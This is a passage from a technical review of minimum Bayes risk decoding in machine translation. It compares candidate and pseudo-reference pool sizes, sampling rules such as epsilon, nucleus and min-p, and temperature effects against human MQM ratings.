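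The bound is too loose for choosing a sample size. With 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size, the middle term is about 2.6 at 1,000 samples, although regret cannot exceed 1. The proof also requires the metric to be an inner product of two embeddings, which COMET and MetricX are not. And since $n$ counts candidates and pseudo-references at once, the bound does not separate their effects.

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, look at the pseudo-references alone. They treat each one as a judge that gives every candidate a score, and compare the judges' average with the rating a human would give. Averaged over the candidates, an exact identity holds:

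$$\text{squared error of the average}=\text{bias}-\text{diversity}$$

Bias is the mean squared error of the scores from individual pseudo-references, and diversity is the mean squared distance of those scores from their average. Suppose a human would rate a translation 70, and its scores against two pseudo-references are 60 and 90. The bias is $(100+400)/2=250$, the diversity is 225, and the difference is 25, which is the squared error of the average score, 75. If both scores were 90, the diversity would be zero and the squared error would be 400. Varied pseudo-references therefore help when their scores fall on both sides of the human rating. Variety alone is not enough, because worse pseudo-references tend to raise the bias as well.

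Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that adding samples does not guarantee improvement. If the scores are independent of one another given the candidate a human would choose, adding samples cannot reduce the available information, and each new sample adds less than the one before. They consider this condition natural for MBR, which scores the pseudo-references separately. But a metric that overrates one candidate against every pseudo-reference violates it, because its errors are then correlated.

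In their experiments, the number of pseudo-references that were worth drawing depended on the task. The team fixed the pool at 64 candidates and raised $M$ from 4 to 64. With ancestral samples as pseudo-references, the scores were:

| Task and dataset | Metric | $M=4$ | $M=16$ | $M=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English–German | COMET | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Translation, English–Russian | COMET | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
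| Dialogue summaries, SAMSum | BERTScore | 28.6 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| News summaries, XSum | BERTScore | 54.2 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Image captions, MSCOCO | BERTScore | 54.9 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| Image captions, NoCaps | BERTScore | 42.9 | 46.8 | 48.6 |

BERTScore compares two texts by the embeddings of their words. Translation scores barely improved beyond 8 pseudo-references, while NoCaps caption scores were still improving at 64. Every row of the table used versions of the same metric for selection and evaluation, so the results show how quickly the averages stabilize but provide little evidence about quality.

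The team also trained eight copies of COMET from different random starting points and averaged their scores. For English–German with 64 pseudo-references, this raised the result from 85.9 to 86.1. The copies learned from the same human ratings, so they probably share most of their persistent errors, which would explain the small gain.

### The first large pools

Early work on sampling-based MBR used small, tied pools. Eikema and Aziz were among the first to enlarge them, using models that translate English to and from German, Romanian and Nepali. They selected translations with BEER, a trained non-neural metric. As they increased the pools from 30 samples to 405, keeping $N=M$, BEER improved steadily. BLEU improved at a similar rate, which they interpreted as showing no overfitting to BEER. This check is weak, though, because both metrics mostly reward wording shared with the reference.

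They then varied the number of candidates $N$ (210 to 1,005) and the number of pseudo-references $M$ (10 to 200) separately. Going beyond 405 candidates helped further, even when using fewer pseudo-references made the average scores less precise. Raising $M$ had diminishing returns, but very small values clearly lowered the scores and made them vary more between runs. A pool of 1,005 candidates with 100 pseudo-references scored higher on BEER than 405 of each in every language pair, and it needed about 100,000 metric evaluations per sentence instead of 164,000.

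A rough average over a few pseudo-references is enough to discard weak candidates. When Eikema and Aziz shortlisted 20 candidates out of 100, 5 pseudo-references produced nearly as good a shortlist as 100 did, though a single one was too noisy. Their two-stage method applies this by cutting 405 candidates to 50 with a fast word-overlap score, then comparing those 50 against 100 pseudo-references with BEER. For about the same computation, it scored 0.4 to 1.1 BEER points higher than comparing all 405 candidates against 13 pseudo-references.

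They acknowledged that some bad translations might exploit the metric, but thought the model was unlikely to give such translations much probability. That argument is stronger for small pools than for large ones, because a rare output is more likely to appear in a large pool.

The study that established MBR with learned metrics came from Google. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 ancestral samples for each source sentence and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. Their main model had 375 million parameters, small by today's standards, and translated news between English and German. They ran MBR with five metrics and had professional translators mark errors in all the outputs. For English to German, the results were:

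| Output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

YiSi is an embedding-based metric that was not trained on human ratings. Only the two BLEURT systems were significantly better than beam search, even though BLEU ranked them far below it. For German to English, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 also had fewer error points than beam search (0.272 against 0.345), but the difference was not significant.

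The table also shows a clear case of metric exploitation. MBR improved the translations but also inflated their scores. Translations selected with BLEURT v0.2 scored higher on that metric than the human translation, 79.0 against 75.6, even though the professional translators gave them more than four times as many error points as the human translation.

Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model of 93 million parameters and had professionals rate the outputs from 0 to 6. MBR raised the BLEURT score slightly over beam search, from 69.7 to 70.5, but lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, MBR had raised the human rating from 4.47 to 4.67.

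To find out which list was responsible, they swapped one list at a time. With both lists from the larger model, the BLEURT score was 79.0. It fell to 76.2 when the weaker model supplied only the pseudo-references, and to 73.0 when the weaker model supplied only the candidates. Poor candidates therefore lowered the score more than poor pseudo-references did. They did not collect human ratings for the mixed systems.

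They also shortened the lists, by random subsampling or by keeping only the model's most probable samples. Random subsampling worked better. Keeping the most probable samples leaves out the less usual wordings that BLEURT often favoured, and distorts the averages because the remaining pseudo-references no longer represent the model's distribution. Eikema and Aziz found that only ancestral samples gave unbiased estimates of such averages. Estimates from beam search outputs or from nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens, were distorted in a similar way.

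When both lists were randomly subsampled, 8 samples were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT for English to German, and 13 for German to English. The pseudo-reference list could be cut much further than the candidate list. For English to German, 1,000 candidates with just 5 pseudo-references kept most of the large improvement over beam search. Scores were still rising at 1,000 samples, and the authors expected larger lists to do better. But BLEURT v0.2 was both the selection metric and the measure of success, so the rising scores could reflect better translations, more exploitation of the metric, or both.

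They also ranked the 1,000 candidates by their BLEURT score against one human translation and checked where different selections fell in that ranking. The median rank of the MBR choice was 8, compared with 18 for the candidate closest to a second human translation. With a large enough $M$, averaging over the model's own translations predicted this score better than a single human reference did.

Comparing samples with one another also protects MBR from some bad candidates. When the team reranked the same 1,000 samples with two reference-free versions of COMET, human ratings fell to 4.05 and 3.44, well below the rating for beam search. Some of the selected sentences were unrelated to the source, which comparison with the other samples would have revealed. These metrics date from 2020 and 2021, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

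### Changing one number at a time

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, held the pool at 256 candidates and used 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references. They translated the English–German test set from WMT 2022 with M2M100, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters, and sampled with an epsilon of 0.02. Five metrics took turns at selecting. For each one, the team evaluated the chosen translations against human references and also averaged the standardised scores of the metrics that had not made the selection:

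| Selection metric | Its own score at $M=4$, 32, 256 | Average of the other metrics at $M=4$, 32, 256 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 21.5, 23.5, 24.1 | −0.71, −0.10, 0.08 |
| chrF | 50.4, 52.2, 52.5 | −0.35, 0.34, 0.44 |
| BLEURT | 59.2, 60.9, 61.1 | −0.20, 0.30, 0.36 |
| COMET | 82.3, 83.1, 83.1 | 0.55, 0.83, 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 79.1, 79.8, 80.0 | −0.43, 0.29, 0.40 |

The baseline, which used no MBR, averaged 0.02 across metrics. Both columns improve as $M$ increases in every row. Most of the improvement is reached by 32 pseudo-references, which is consistent with averaging mainly reducing random variation from sampling. COMET's high figures in the last column are partly due to CometKiwi, one of the "other" metrics, which shares training data with COMET.

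Some error also remained as the number of pseudo-references, $M$, grew. With BLEURT as the selection metric, BLEU rose from 20.5 to 21.8 but stayed below the baseline's 23.2. Some of the remaining gap may only reflect different wording, but the study had no human ratings to test this.

Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that expanding the search space worsens overfitting by giving MBR more opportunities to exploit the metric. That may well be true of $N$, for the reasons given in the previous section, but they did not test it in this experiment because they kept the search space at 256 candidates throughout. Enlarging the set of pseudo-references improved the average of the other metrics in all five cases.

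The proposed remedy treats the table of candidate-by-pseudo-reference scores as a simple shared pattern plus noise, and keeps only the table's one to three strongest components before averaging. With BLEURT as the selection metric and 256 pseudo-references, keeping one component raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3 but lowered BLEURT from 61.1 to 60.1.

For a comparison that also varies $N$, there is earlier data from Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*. They drew 1,024 samples per text from PaLM, a Google language model, in its version with 8 billion parameters. MetricX made the selections, and the 2022 version of COMET served as the held-out metric. Their purpose was to save computation, so they tried many combinations of list sizes, and rearranging their English–German results separates the two numbers.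 Higher is better for both metrics here:

| Fixed | Varied | MetricX (selecting) | COMET (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M=16$ | $N=32$ | 75.95 | 83.35 |
| $M=16$ | $N=64$ | 76.33 | 83.38 |
| $M=16$ | $N=128$ | 76.59 | 83.28 |
| $M=16$ | $N=256$ | 76.75 | 83.11 |
| $N=128$ | $M=4$ | 74.96 | 82.18 |
| $N=128$ | $M=16$ | 76.59 | 83.28 |
| $N=128$ | $M=64$ | 76.93 | 83.48 |
| $N=128$ | $M=128$ | 77.01 | 83.52 |

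Adding pseudo-references improved both metrics, as in the newer study. Adding candidates kept improving MetricX, but COMET peaked at 64 candidates and then fell. This would be expected if searching more candidates makes the metric's errors easier to exploit, though the drop is only about a quarter of a point. For German to English, COMET barely changed as $N$ grew, staying between 79.88 and 79.93 with 16 pseudo-references.

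The losses at small $M$ may also arise because Trabelsi and colleagues took the pseudo-references from the candidate pool, so a few candidates had an exact match in the list and the rest did not. With 4 pseudo-references, a candidate's exact match supplies one of the four scores in its average. Drawing the pseudo-references separately would remove this advantage.

Human raters did not confirm that the larger pool was worse. Trabelsi and colleagues had professional translators evaluate 65 English–German segments on which the methods they compared had all chosen different translations:

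| Candidates × pseudo-references | COMET, full test set | MQM, 65 segments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 83.33 | 1.169 |
| 64 × 64 | 83.59 | 1.566 |
| 256 × 16 | 83.11 | 1.746 |

The two smaller settings need the same number of metric evaluations, and the balanced one did better on both measures. Between the two balanced settings, COMET scores were higher with 64 samples, but the translators preferred 256. The human evaluation sample is small, and the authors give it limited statistical weight. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to read a small drop in one held-out metric as a drop in quality.

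## Sampling rules and temperature

Two pools of the same size can hold very different translations if they were sampled under different rules, because the sampling rule limits which tokens the model can draw. A looser rule lets more unusual wordings into the pool, along with more mistranslations that the selection metric might overrate.

### The formulas

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at one step, given the source and the text so far. Each rule first fixes a set $A$ of allowed tokens, then draws $v$ from that set with probability

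$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w\in A}p(w)^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. The rules differ only in the set $A$:

| Rule | Allowed tokens | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | the whole vocabulary | – |
| Top-k | the $k$ most probable tokens | $k=10$ or $50$ |
| Nucleus (top-p) | the smallest set of most probable tokens that holds at least a fraction $c$ of the probability | $c=0.9$ |
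| Epsilon | every token with $p(v)\ge\epsilon$ | $\epsilon=0.02$ |
| Min-p | every token at least $b$ times as probable as the top token | $b=0.1$ |

Min-p is the newest of these sampling rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with $b=0.1$. If the top token has a probability of 0.8, the rule drops every token below 0.08. If the top token has a probability of only 0.05, the rule keeps tokens down to 0.005, so the allowed set grows when the model's probabilities are spread out.

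At temperature 1, the allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities. Temperature 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling. If one token has a probability of 0.50 and another 0.02, the first is 25 times as likely as the second at temperature 1, 5 times as likely at temperature 2, and 625 times as likely at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

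In the formulas in Freitag and colleagues' 2023 study of samplers, the epsilon threshold applies to the probability before temperature. This order affects which tokens can be sampled. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, a threshold of 0.02 removes the second token when applied before temperature. Applying a temperature of 2 first raises that token's probability to about 0.09, so it passes the threshold.

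Nucleus sampling and min-p also depend on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, but top-k does not, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, note that the developers of min-p applied temperature after truncation in one human evaluation and before it in the next. The same pair of settings can therefore produce different sampling distributions in different programs.

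### One distribution traced through each rule

In the next-token distribution from earlier, which Freitag and colleagues plotted, five tokens had probabilities of at least 2%, including the correct one at 19.3%. The rest of the 32,000-token vocabulary, the tail, had a combined probability of 21.4%.

The remaining values in the example below are invented so that the sums are exact. The other four leading tokens have probabilities of 40%, 10%, 6% and 3.3%, ten tail tokens have 1% each, another 114 have 0.1% each, and the rest have zero. Truncation comes before temperature throughout.

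| Rule | Tokens allowed | Correct token, $\tau=1$ | Any tail token, $\tau=1$ | Correct token, $\tau=2$ | Any tail token, $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | 129 | 19.3% | 21.4% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Top-k, 10 | 10 | 23.1% | 6.0% | 19.0% | 21.6% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 29 | 21.4% | 12.7% | 13.5% | 44.3% |
| Epsilon, 0.02 | 5 | 24.6% | 0% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 4 | 25.6% | 0% | 26.9% | 0% |

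At temperature 1 the rules differ moderately. At temperature 2, ancestral sampling picks a tail token 72% of the time. This share would be higher with a real vocabulary, where the remaining 31,871 tokens would not have zero probability. If each had a probability of one in ten million at temperature 1, the tail's share at temperature 2 would rise to about 89%.

With 1,024 candidates at temperature 2, Freitag and colleagues report BLEURT scores of 45 for ancestral sampling, 65 for top-k and 70 for nucleus, all below beam search at 74.4. Epsilon sampling scored 79.6.

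Truncation cancels only part of temperature's effect, though. In the example, epsilon sampling at temperature 2 still allows only five tokens, but it draws the least likely of them 10% of the time instead of 4%.

Top-k sampling allows the same number of tokens at every step. With $k=10$, it allows nine poor tokens when one token is almost certain, and excludes forty suitable ones when there are fifty. Nucleus sampling adapts the number of tokens to the distribution, but it may need many tokens to reach its probability threshold. Freitag and colleagues show a step where it took almost 400 tokens to cover 90% of the probability.

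### How small chances add up

A sentence gives the sampler many chances to draw a tail token. If the chance is 1% at each step, the share of 30-token sentences with at least one tail token is

$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%$$

For 100 tokens, the share is 63%. Steps as uncertain as the plotted one raise it much faster. Just five of them give a 70% chance of at least one tail token.

These figures overstate the harm to the final translation. A tail token may be a correct but unusual word, and if 26% of candidates contain one, a pool of 1,024 still has more than 750 without any. Tail tokens lower the quality of the output only if they cause errors and the metric selects a candidate that contains them, or if the damaged samples distort the averages in MBR decoding.

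### Where the tail comes from

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, introduced epsilon sampling along with an argument for why truncation should help. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

$$p(v)=\lambda\,P^*(v)+(1-\lambda)\,Q(v)$$

$P^*$ is the true distribution of the next word in human text, and $Q$ spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Training produces something like $Q$ because the penalty for a word that occurs is $-\log p(v)$, which grows without limit as $p(v)$ approaches zero, so the model learns to give every word a little probability. This extra probability is useful for scoring text but harmful for generating it. Truncation is meant to undo the mixing by keeping only the words that are possible under $P^*$.

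They demonstrate the harm with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases. When this model is mixed with a uniform distribution, it produces nonsense as soon as sampling picks a word from the uniform part. The resulting four-word context never occurred in training, so the model has no useful counts for the next word. Neural models handle unfamiliar contexts better, but one bad token can still make later ones worse.

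Hewitt and colleagues derive two principles from the mixture. A rule should never remove a word with a high probability, and when all words have low probabilities, it should remove only those that are low relative to the rest. Nucleus sampling breaks the first principle. For example, GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so a nucleus of 0.95 allows no other continuation. Epsilon sampling breaks the second because thousands of words are reasonable after "The", and most of them fall below any practical threshold.

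The method they recommended was therefore a variant called eta sampling, which lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out:

$$\eta=\min\!\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. When human judges compared long English documents from GPT-2, they preferred eta sampling 53% of the time and nucleus sampling 40% of the time. The human study did not include epsilon sampling. Epsilon, eta and nucleus sampling nearly tied on an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text.

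Freitag and colleagues argue that epsilon sampling's weakness matters less in translation, because the source sentence leaves few valid continuations at each step. Their threshold of 0.02 is also 20 to 200 times as high as the values Hewitt and colleagues tried, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001. It allows at most 50 tokens at any step. If every token falls below it, the formula allows none, so a program needs a fallback such as taking the most probable token.

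### What professional translators preferred

Freitag and colleagues ran their comparison on news translation between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions, using models with 581 million parameters. They used the 1,024 samples per sentence as both candidates and pseudo-references, and selected translations with BLEURT. Four to seven professional translators rated the output for each language pair.

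The team tuned the samplers on the English–German test set by BLEURT score and used the same settings for the other three pairs. The English–German results were:

| Output | BLEURT (selecting) | COMET (held out) | Mean log-probability | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.02, $\tau=1$ | 78.6 | 61.9 | −10.8 | 1.04 |
| Top-k 10, $\tau=1$ | 79.0 | 61.9 | −13.6 | 1.13 |
| Top-k 50, $\tau=1$ | 79.1 | 61.3 | −15.6 | 1.15 |
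| Ancestral, $\tau=1$ | 78.9 | 61.1 | −15.0 | 1.16 |
| Nucleus 0.9, $\tau=1.5$ | 78.9 | 60.8 | −15.8 | 1.25 |
| Epsilon 0.02, $\tau=2$ | 79.6 | 60.0 | −20.5 | 1.26 |
| Beam search | 74.4 | 58.0 | −5.4 | 1.36 |
| Human translation | 76.1 | 59.0 | −30.6 | 0.55 |

Every sampler beat beam search on both BLEURT and MQM. Among the samplers, however, the one with the highest BLEURT score had the most MQM error points, and the one with the lowest had the fewest. Raising the temperature of epsilon sampling from 1 to 2 increased BLEURT by one point and MQM error points by 21%. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature exploits weaknesses in BLEURT.

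The other three pairs support this only in part:

| Output | English–Chinese BLEURT | MQM | German–English BLEURT | MQM | Chinese–English BLEURT | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.02, $\tau=1$ | 67.2 | 3.61 | 76.1 | 1.07 | 70.2 | 3.02 |
| Top-k 10, $\tau=1$ | 67.8 | 3.97 | 76.3 | 1.31 | 70.4 | 3.12 |
| Top-k 50, $\tau=1$ | 68.5 | 4.10 | 76.3 | 1.38 | 70.2 | 3.29 |
| Ancestral, $\tau=1$ | 68.5 | 4.12 | 76.2 | 1.40 | 70.1 | 3.49 |
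| Nucleus 0.9, $\tau=1.5$ | 68.6 | 4.09 | 76.3 | 1.22 | 69.8 | 3.57 |
| Epsilon 0.02, $\tau=2$ | 68.9 | 4.40 | 76.4 | 1.25 | 70.1 | 3.38 |
| Beam search | 61.9 | 4.77 | 74.5 | 1.43 | 65.8 | 3.61 |
| Human translation | 63.5 | 1.86 | 73.5 | 1.26 | 69.6 | 1.53 |

The same reversal appeared in English–Chinese. In German–English, all six BLEURT scores were within 0.3 points of one another, and settings with higher BLEURT scores tended to have fewer errors, except for epsilon sampling at temperature 1. In Chinese–English, BLEURT scores broadly matched the translators' judgments, and temperature 2 did not raise the BLEURT score.

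Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 had the fewest error points of any sampler in all four language pairs. Its lead over each of the others was statistically significant, except over top-k 10 in Chinese–English. Some of the margins over beam search were very small, such as 3.57 against 3.61 for nucleus sampling in Chinese–English.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 with epsilon sampling eliminated between 50% and 69% of the improvement over beam search, depending on the language pair.

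Some of this would have shown up in held-out metrics. Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 had the best COMET score, or tied for it, in three of the four language pairs, but ranked fifth of the six settings in English–Chinese. It had the best BLEU score of the six in every pair. BLEU was a poor guide in other respects, since beam search had the best BLEU score, or tied for it, in all four pairs, and the translators found more errors in beam search than in any of the selected outputs.

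### Log-probability as a measure of drift

With epsilon sampling in English–German, the mean log-probability the model assigned to the selected translations fell from −10.8 at temperature 1 to −20.5 at temperature 2. If these are natural logarithms, the typical selected translation became about 16,000 times less probable. In the other language pairs, the mean fell by 4.5 to 10.1.

For English–German, ranking the samplers by log-probability gives nearly the same order as ranking them by MQM, and samplers that drifted less generally had fewer errors. The two rankings are also close for the two Chinese pairs. They differ more for German–English, where nucleus sampling at temperature 1.5 and epsilon sampling at temperature 2 drifted the most but had fewer errors than top-k or ancestral sampling.

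Low-probability outputs can be good translations. The human translations were by far the least probable outputs in every pair, and in three of the four they had the fewest errors. Beam search had the most probable outputs and the most errors. A human translator chooses an unusual wording because it fits the source, whereas a sampler draws one by chance and the metric is then used to judge whether it fits. Drift is therefore a warning sign when comparing samplers for the same model and metric, but a poor measure of quality elsewhere.

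### Why small pools favour low temperatures

Freitag and colleagues also varied the pool size, from one candidate to 1,024. Lower temperatures gave higher BLEURT scores for small pools, while higher temperatures usually did for large pools, though the top-k settings ended up with almost equal scores. They reason that a small pool offers few translations to choose from, so the tokens should be likely ones, while a large pool can include riskier ones.

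The normal model from earlier makes this precise. A winner's average score is the pool's mean plus $s\,m(N)$. Raising the temperature lowers the mean but increases the spread $s$, and a large pool makes more use of the spread. Suppose that single draws average 70 points with a spread of 4 at a low temperature, and 60 points with a spread of 8 at a high one. Suppose also that the metric's errors average zero and that quality accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores at both temperatures ($r^2=0.25$):

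| Pool size $N$ | Score, low $\tau$ | Score, high $\tau$ | Quality, low $\tau$ | Quality, high $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.1 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| 64 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 64.7 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 72.8 | 65.7 |
| 1,024 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 73.2 | 66.5 |

The high temperature gives a higher selection score from about 100 candidates, but the low temperature gives higher quality until $m(N)$ reaches 10, which takes more than $e^{50}$ candidates. With a perfect metric, score and quality would be the same, so the high temperature would also give higher quality from about 100 candidates. The best temperature for a large pool therefore depends on how accurate the metric is, and tuning temperature by the selection score will tend to set it too high.

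With 1,024 candidates, BLEURT favoured temperature 2 for both English–German and English–Chinese, while the translators favoured temperature 1. The team had no human ratings for small pools and left that question to future work.

Very low temperatures fail for a different reason. As the temperature approaches zero, every candidate becomes the same greedy output, so reranking has nothing to choose between. Wu, Troshin and colleagues observed this in *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. They translated from English into six languages and used a large version of CometKiwi to pick the best of up to 30 candidates. A temperature of 1 was close to the best for reranking, while lower temperatures were better for generating a single translation.

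The result may seem to favour a higher temperature than expected for thirty candidates, which is a small pool by the standards of the 2023 study. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues also truncated, with a top-k of 20 and a nucleus of 0.8. Raising the temperature is less risky when truncation has removed most of the tail. On the distribution traced above, a nucleus of 0.8 alone would allow only seven tokens and cut the tail's share from 21.4% to 2.5%.

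They also tested a way to vary candidates that does not rely on temperature. After each translation, they asked the model to translate again for a better version, with its earlier attempts still in view. This produced useful variety even with greedy decoding. With 30 candidates and selection by CometKiwi, the average results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Candidates | COMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
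|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 81.33 | 3.98 |
| 30 independent samples | 83.47 | 3.01 |
| 30 successive attempts, all earlier ones in view | 83.28 | 2.69 |
| 30 successive attempts, only the first and latest in view | 83.72 | 2.56 |

Native speakers judged the successive attempts, each made with all earlier ones in view, to be more fluent and better in style than the independent samples, but less accurate. The authors suggest that the source sentence loses influence as the conversation grows. Changing how candidates vary therefore changes which errors the metric has to detect.

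### How much the threshold explains

Freitag and colleagues think epsilon sampling works mainly because it blocks any translation that contains even one token below the threshold. To support this, they examined major errors that the translators had marked in the output of other samplers, and they give three German–English examples. In one, the source sentence is about a security service monitoring the curfew. The top-k translation has a guard who "keeps watch over the area", and the nucleus translation has one who watches "the premises". Both "area" and "premises" had probabilities below 0.02. In all three examples, every major error contained at least one such token, so none of these translations could have entered the epsilon pool.

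The examples show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is, because they include no count of low-probability tokens in correct passages. If one token in ten were below the threshold, 41% of five-token passages would contain at least one, whether or not they had an error. The very low log-probability of the human translations suggests that good wording contains many such tokens.

The MQM results also show that most errors do not require the tokens that the threshold excludes. Epsilon sampling excluded every token with a probability below 0.02, yet at temperature 1 its translations still had 76% to 90% as many error points as translations from ancestral sampling.

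Raising the temperature to 2 does not change which tokens epsilon sampling excludes after a given prefix. But in English–German and English–Chinese, epsilon sampling at temperature 2 produced more errors than ancestral sampling at temperature 1, which excludes no tokens. Sampling the less likely of the allowed tokens too often can harm translation quality as much as sampling from the tail.

The comparison also depends on how the settings were chosen. Freitag and colleagues picked settings for human evaluation largely by BLEURT, which favored temperature 2 for epsilon sampling. They added temperature 1 to measure the effect of temperature, and it did best in the human evaluation. If they had evaluated epsilon sampling only at temperature 2, it would have come last among the samplers in two of the four language pairs.

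The translators did not rate nucleus sampling at temperature 1 or ancestral sampling below temperature 1, and either might have done better than the settings they did rate. The human ratings support epsilon sampling over top-k and ancestral sampling at temperature 1, but they do not show whether it beats nucleus sampling at an equally low temperature.

Freitag and colleagues also report that 1,024 epsilon samples cover more of the model's total probability than the same number from other samplers, and suggest that the epsilon samples may be more diverse. But a sampler that concentrates on likely sentences would cover more probability even if its samples were less diverse. The selected translations have higher log-probability, which fits this second explanation better.

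The study used the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, so it cannot show which of the two benefited from truncation. Kamigaito and colleagues separated them by fixing 64 epsilon-sampled candidates and drawing the pseudo-references by ancestral, top-k, nucleus or epsilon sampling, or by beam search. On most datasets, ancestral pseudo-references had the largest individual errors, but their scores were also more varied, and they sometimes gave the best result. Top-k pseudo-references had the smallest individual errors on most datasets but less varied scores. A system could therefore truncate only the candidates, but the evidence for doing so is weak because the same metric selected and evaluated the outputs.

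### Tests with large language models

An epsilon of 0.02 has since become a common choice. Soetedjo and colleagues used it in the experiment described in the previous section. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), citing the 2023 study, used it to draw pools of 20 and 50 candidates from Tower-V2, a family of language models specialised for translation.

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, retested part of its advantage. They used ALMA-7B-R, a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had tuned for translation. From about 473,000 English sentences, they took those for which the model had produced a hallucination, here a translation largely unrelated to the source or stuck in repetition. They then drew 40 new candidates for each sentence and let a metric choose.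 Averaged over five target languages, the results at temperature 1 were:

| Selection rule | CometKiwi, ancestral | CometKiwi, epsilon 0.02 | Hallucinations fixed, ancestral | Hallucinations fixed, epsilon 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with COMET | 67.1 | 71.3 | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| MBR with LaBSE | 67.5 | 71.3 | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Reranking with COMET | 69.2 | 72.7 | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Reranking with LaBSE | 64.2 | 70.7 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

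Epsilon sampling raised the CometKiwi score for every selection rule in every language, 20 comparisons in all. The largest gain came with reranking by LaBSE, which compares the meanings of sentences across languages. This is reassuring because LaBSE is not related to CometKiwi the way COMET is. The share of hallucinations fixed improved less consistently. With COMET-based MBR into Russian, for example, it fell from 99.5% to 98.4%.

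With COMET-based MBR and epsilon sampling, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the CometKiwi score from 71.3 to 55.4 and the share of hallucinations fixed from 97.9% to 94.2%. With 1,024 candidates, the same two settings had beaten beam search in the 2023 study. The smaller pool would explain some of the difference, since 40 candidates leave less chance of finding a good one among many poor ones. The order of truncation and temperature could also matter, because a threshold applied after temperature can let in tokens that the original probabilities would have excluded.

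With LaBSE reranking and epsilon sampling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the CometKiwi score from 70.7 to 72.6 but reduced the share of hallucinations fixed from 99.6% to 97.7%. The model's likely output for these sentences was already a hallucination, so sampling at a lower temperature may have produced it more often.

The retest supports epsilon sampling over ancestral sampling for one language model. It does not settle how epsilon sampling compares with nucleus sampling, because Tang and colleagues report nucleus results only at temperature 1.5. The test sentences were also far from typical, since hallucinations occurred in under half a percent of sentences in every language. No human rated the samplers, so the finding that professional translators preferred epsilon sampling still comes only from the 2023 models.

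The evidence on min-p comes from a different use of sampling. Its developers claimed it gives better and more varied text than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the human ratings behind that claim and found a significant advantage in only 1 of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. They also tested nine language model sizes, with and without post-training, on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each sampler, min-p was largely indistinguishable from top-k, nucleus and plain temperature sampling.

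Testing an equal number of settings per sampler matters because trying more settings and reporting the best one raises the result by selection alone, just as a larger pool raises the selection score. The 2023 translation study was fairly balanced in this respect, with five to seven plotted settings per sampler. But the min-p experiments scored single answers, with no metric choosing among candidates. A sampler that makes no difference to single answers could still change the rare, high-scoring errors in a pool that selection tends to pick.

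## Beam width and n-best lists

Beam search can also fill a candidate pool, because it can return several complete translations. A wider beam gives a larger pool, but the extra candidates are the next most probable outputs the search could find, rather than independent draws from the model. Most of them closely resemble candidates already in the list.

### How beam search builds its list

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe the usual beam search algorithm in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. The search starts from an empty translation. At each step it extends every unfinished translation with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the translation's probability by the token's, and keeps the most probable results, up to the beam width. A finished translation is carried forward with its probability unchanged and is ranked against the extended ones. The search stops when the most probable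 translation is finished, or it can continue until every translation in the beam is finished, which gives an n-best list.

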